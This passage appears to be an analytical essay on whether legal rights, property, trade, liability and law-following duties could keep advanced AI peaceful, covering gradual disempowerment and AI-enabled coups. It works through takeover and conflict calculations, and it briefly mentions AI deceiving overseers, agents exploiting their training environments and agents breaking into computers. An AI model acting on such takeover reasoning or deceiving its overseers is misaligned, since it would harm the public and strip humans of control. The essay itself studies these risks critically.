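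Contract rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. With them, the AI does better by trading if it expects humans to trade, but it still does better by attacking if it expects humans to attack. *Consider granting AIs freedom* makes the related argument that a system with no lawful way to pursue its goals has a reason to deceive people, who must then watch it more and more closely.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Neither case involved a side that would soon stop needing the other.

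The calculation also makes peace look too attractive. In it, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned by trading. A real attacker might keep its earnings. It would then compare the 5,000 only with what it could earn from future trades, so peace would be the better choice only while at least 1,667 trades remained. If both sides knew when the trading would end, each would want to attack before the other did, and peace could break down from the start. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result needs a game with no fixed end.

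They leave out discounting, the preference for a gain now over the same gain later, and write that including it would generally just require more trades. More trades are enough only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades adds up to only 3,000. The discount has to stay below 0.06% per trade for the total to pass 5,000. A small chance that the relationship will break down before each trade has the same effect.

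### Will people have anything to sell?

An AI might first trade with people for the land and machines they own. Salib and Goldstein concede that once it has bought what it wants, peace between AIs and humans depends on trade in human labour. They think people could keep selling their labour even to an AI that does every job better, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI could maintain its own servers, but doing so would use chip time worth $1,000 to it. A slower human technician charges $300, so the AI hires the technician. A more capable AI would earn even more from its chips and could afford to pay the technician more.

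This works only if the technician doesn't use up a resource the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. If electricity is scarce, the energy that keeps the technician alive might be worth $2,000 to the AI, twice as much as the chip time the technician frees. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI in this position would do better to take the power and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would build fusion plants and end the shortage.

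It might also build a robot that maintains the servers for $10. The technician would then have to work for less than $10, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that most horses could not earn subsistence wages. Salib and Goldstein suggest banning AI systems from improving at tasks where people still have an advantage. That would protect some jobs, but it would deny people cheaper goods, and the ban would have to hold wherever AI systems could work.

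Even without trade, both sides have a reason to avoid a war that would destroy much of what they want. In Salib and Goldstein's example, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Fighting would therefore get each side 40% of the original resources on average, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

The terms of peace get worse for people as the AI gets stronger. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning a war, it could expect to end up with 72% of the economy, and people with only 8%. Peace would still be possible, but people could get at most 28%. If people have the 90% chance today and expect the odds to reverse, they could expect 72% by fighting now, so waiting for 28% makes sense only if the economy will grow to at least 2.6 times its present size. Salib and Goldstein expect trade with AI to create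 enormous wealth, which could be enough. But people would also have to trust the AI to leave them their share.

### Could people live on what they own?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi tries to make an argument that doesn't depend on human labour. In an AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says that people could be "pure rentiers", living on income from property, and that AI systems would still leave them alone because seizing the property might disrupt capital markets.

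*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* begins with the calculation that theft pays if the property's value minus the cost of stealing it exceeds what the owner could produce with it. This seems at first to imply that a strong AI would simply take what it wanted. Suppose a farm earns its owner $10,000, would be worth $1 million to an AI as a site for computers, and would cost $50,000 to seize. If several AI systems bid for the farm, its price will rise towards $1 million, and seizing it will look much cheaper than buying it.

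Assadi answers that theft does much more harm than it first appears to. All the property in Alaska, apart from what the federal government owns, is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could easily take it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would be safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks abolished most private property after 1918, the economy collapsed, and Lenin reversed course within a few years. AI systems with their own property would have the same reason to protect everyone's.

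The argument can apply to systems far more capable than people, but it fails if one AI dominates the rest, because nobody could threaten it. Assadi thinks this would probably require AI to improve its own software explosively, and puts the chance at 5–10%. An explosion needs each doubling of total research effort to more than double the software's efficiency. He thinks recent progress may have met that condition, but more chips and data helped, and their supply couldn't grow fast enough during an explosion. Developers are still pursuing AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as centering on AI that helps build better AI.

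A group of AI systems could also protect one another's property but not people's. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that several AI systems might build a single successor to pursue their combined goals. A commenter in a forum discussion of Hanson's *Why Not Wait on AI Risk?* expects any rival groups of AI systems to find their human allies more of a burden than a help.

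Assadi replies that bargaining is hard even for perfectly rational parties, because they can hide what they know and break promises. He expects mixed alliances of people and AI to form if the technology spreads gradually. Amazon is far better organised than an ice cream seller on a beach, but both belong to the same economy, and the seller's property is safe. Aboriginal Tasmanians, by contrast, had no place in the legal system of the European settlers who almost wiped them out in the 19th century.

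Much depends on whether AI systems would see an attack on people as a threat to themselves. Taking Alaskans' property would frighten other Americans because Alaskans are much like them. But people take land from wild animals without worrying about their own houses. Assadi thinks people would trade with animals if they could talk to them, but that doesn't show that AI systems would feel threatened by a rule that applied only to humans.

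### Making the AI pay

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have rights partly so that courts can punish them. A court could fine an AI that had $10 million, or bar it from certain kinds of business, as it can bar a dishonest lawyer. In return for its rights, the AI would have to keep records for regulators, and it couldn't buy weapons or political influence, or improve itself without human supervision. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI become uncontrollable, since the violation might not have hurt anyone yet. This is close to Hanson's and Weil's idea of charging for near misses, except that the AI itself would pay.

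Some of liability's old problems return. An AI that has $10 million and endangers $1 billion of other people's property is judgment-proof, because it couldn't pay for most of the damage. Hanson expects AI wages to stay close to the cost of running the systems, because anyone can copy them, so most might have little to lose. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to copy themselves, which might keep wages higher, but a developer could still make copies. A developer could also protect its own money by giving dangerous work to a legally independent AI, as other companies do with subsidiaries that have few assets. The law would therefore have to keep the developer liable as well.

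Developers might also stop training AI systems if those systems could keep their own earnings. Assadi sees an advantage in letting them keep the money, because a company would then invest more in alignment so that its systems chose to repay it. But a system that cares about repaying its developer doesn't necessarily care about anyone else. If the training worked perfectly, the AI would hand over everything it earned, and its property rights would have no practical effect.

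Salib and Goldstein would grant AI systems rights as soon as the systems can use them well, before they are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate. They recognise that rights could be hard to take back, but expect people to unite against AI after a frightening enough attack. A peaceful AI couldn't rely on its rights, though, if people could easily cancel every AI's rights after one had done something terrible. Without that power, people might be unable to undo an early mistake.

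Salib and Goldstein intend rights for moderate-power AI systems. They think rights would make little difference to the danger from low-power systems, which people can control anyway, and none to the danger from high-power systems, which people can't control. In the worst case, a moderate-power system uses its rights to grow rich, becomes a high-power system and then attacks. Rights would have delayed the conflict until people could no longer win it. Salib and Goldstein think the benefits outweigh this danger, but only because conflict without rights is practically certain in their model. If the real probability of conflict without rights is 10%, the case for giving AI systems money and legal power is much weaker.

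### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and a colleague make a more modest proposal. They would impose legal duties directly on AI agents and have developers design agents to refuse illegal orders, at least where the stakes are high. The agents wouldn't need property or the right to sue. Salib and Goldstein's objection that punishment can't deter an AI is weaker here, because this proposal relies on the agent's training rather than its fear of a fine.

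Such duties could also fill a gap in today's liability law, which makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs but doesn't treat AI systems as able to commit them. If agents had a legal duty not to break into computers, a court could find that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had violated it, and a law could then make OpenAI pay without proof of what its staff intended or how careful they had been. This would give developers a strong reason to train agents that obey the law, and would work for any system whose owner still controls it.

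Getting AI to obey the law depends on training that works, and OpenAI's training has sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. A commenter on Hanson's 2009 post asked why people who can build robots that value the law shouldn't also give them other good values. One answer is that the law is an easier target than "good values" because people have already written it down and mostly agree to live by it. But a developer that can reliably train an AI to obey the law has already solved much of the alignment problem.

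*Superintelligence and Law* raises the separate concern that AI systems may come to write, interpret and enforce the law as well as obey it. If they do, their obedience to the law would protect people only as long as people still have a say in what the law is.

### When owners no longer need the public

Companies and governments have so far served the public partly because they needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose most of their influence as AI took over these roles, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Changes in the economy, politics and culture would reinforce one another, since people who had lost their economic power would find it harder to defend their political power.

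If a government spends $10 billion on schools and gets back $12 billion in tax because educated people earn more, it has a selfish reason to keep the schools open. If AI did nearly all the work in the economy, the schools might bring in only $1 billion, and the government would keep them open only if voters insisted or its leaders cared.

The checks on AI companies would weaken too. A company that sells mainly to other automated companies can ignore a public boycott. OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman back by threatening to leave, but obedient AI systems wouldn't make that threat. Butterick, a lawyer for plaintiffs who are suing AI companies, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could erode democracy just by concentrating capital further, with no malfunction or ill will.

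Hanson takes part of this danger seriously. In the Quillette essay, he writes that if AI took over the economy suddenly, its owners would do well but nearly everyone else would lose most of their wealth, including the ability to earn a living. He proposes insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of assets such as chips, energy and land if AI took most jobs. People could buy it while it was still cheap. But it would have to pay out when the owners of those assets had the most power relative to everyone else.

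One objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that people start with all the property and all the votes. Many own shares through their pensions, and if AI systems reliably do what people want, people can use them to protect their own interests. In a much richer economy, even a small stake could pay for a comfortable life. But many people own almost nothing and would have to rely on their votes instead. Owners might also lose influence if competition forced them to leave more and more decisions to AI.

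Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's work. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tends to make governments less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. Norway was a secure democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Norway's example suggests people should settle how to share AI's profits while governments still need their work. But an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, which a state run by AI might not.

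### Using AI to seize power

An owner could also use AI to take power outright. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI removes one of the main obstacles to a coup, the need to get many people to cooperate. They worry most about three situations: a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader, someone builds a secret loyalty into systems that others rely on, or a small group has access to much better AI than anyone else. A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could lead such a coup.

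Fisher points out that most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can do. Machines might not refuse. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* makes the same point about civil servants. Officials who break the law risk prison and their reputations, but these risks would not deter an AI system built for perfect obedience. One such system might eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies.

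Liability can't deter someone who expects to seize power and control the courts. They would face damages or prison only if they failed, so better AI weakens the deterrent by making success more likely. AI could make such a takeover possible even if people controlled it perfectly. It could also be less capable than an AI that could defeat humanity by itself, because the plotters would start with money, legal authority or an army.

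There are good reasons to doubt that an AI company could do this soon. Its data centres sit in countries whose governments have armies and can cut off the electricity. Its competitors have similar systems, and its employees could raise the alarm. These obstacles would do less to stop a head of state who already commands the army, and they would weaken if one company got far ahead or replaced most of its staff with AI.

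Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful ones. The first measure deliberately limits an owner's control. An army's AI would have to disobey its commander if an order was illegal, so somebody other than the commander would have to decide how to train it. Sharing access makes it harder for one group to get far ahead, but it also puts dangerous abilities in more hands, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the race less safe.
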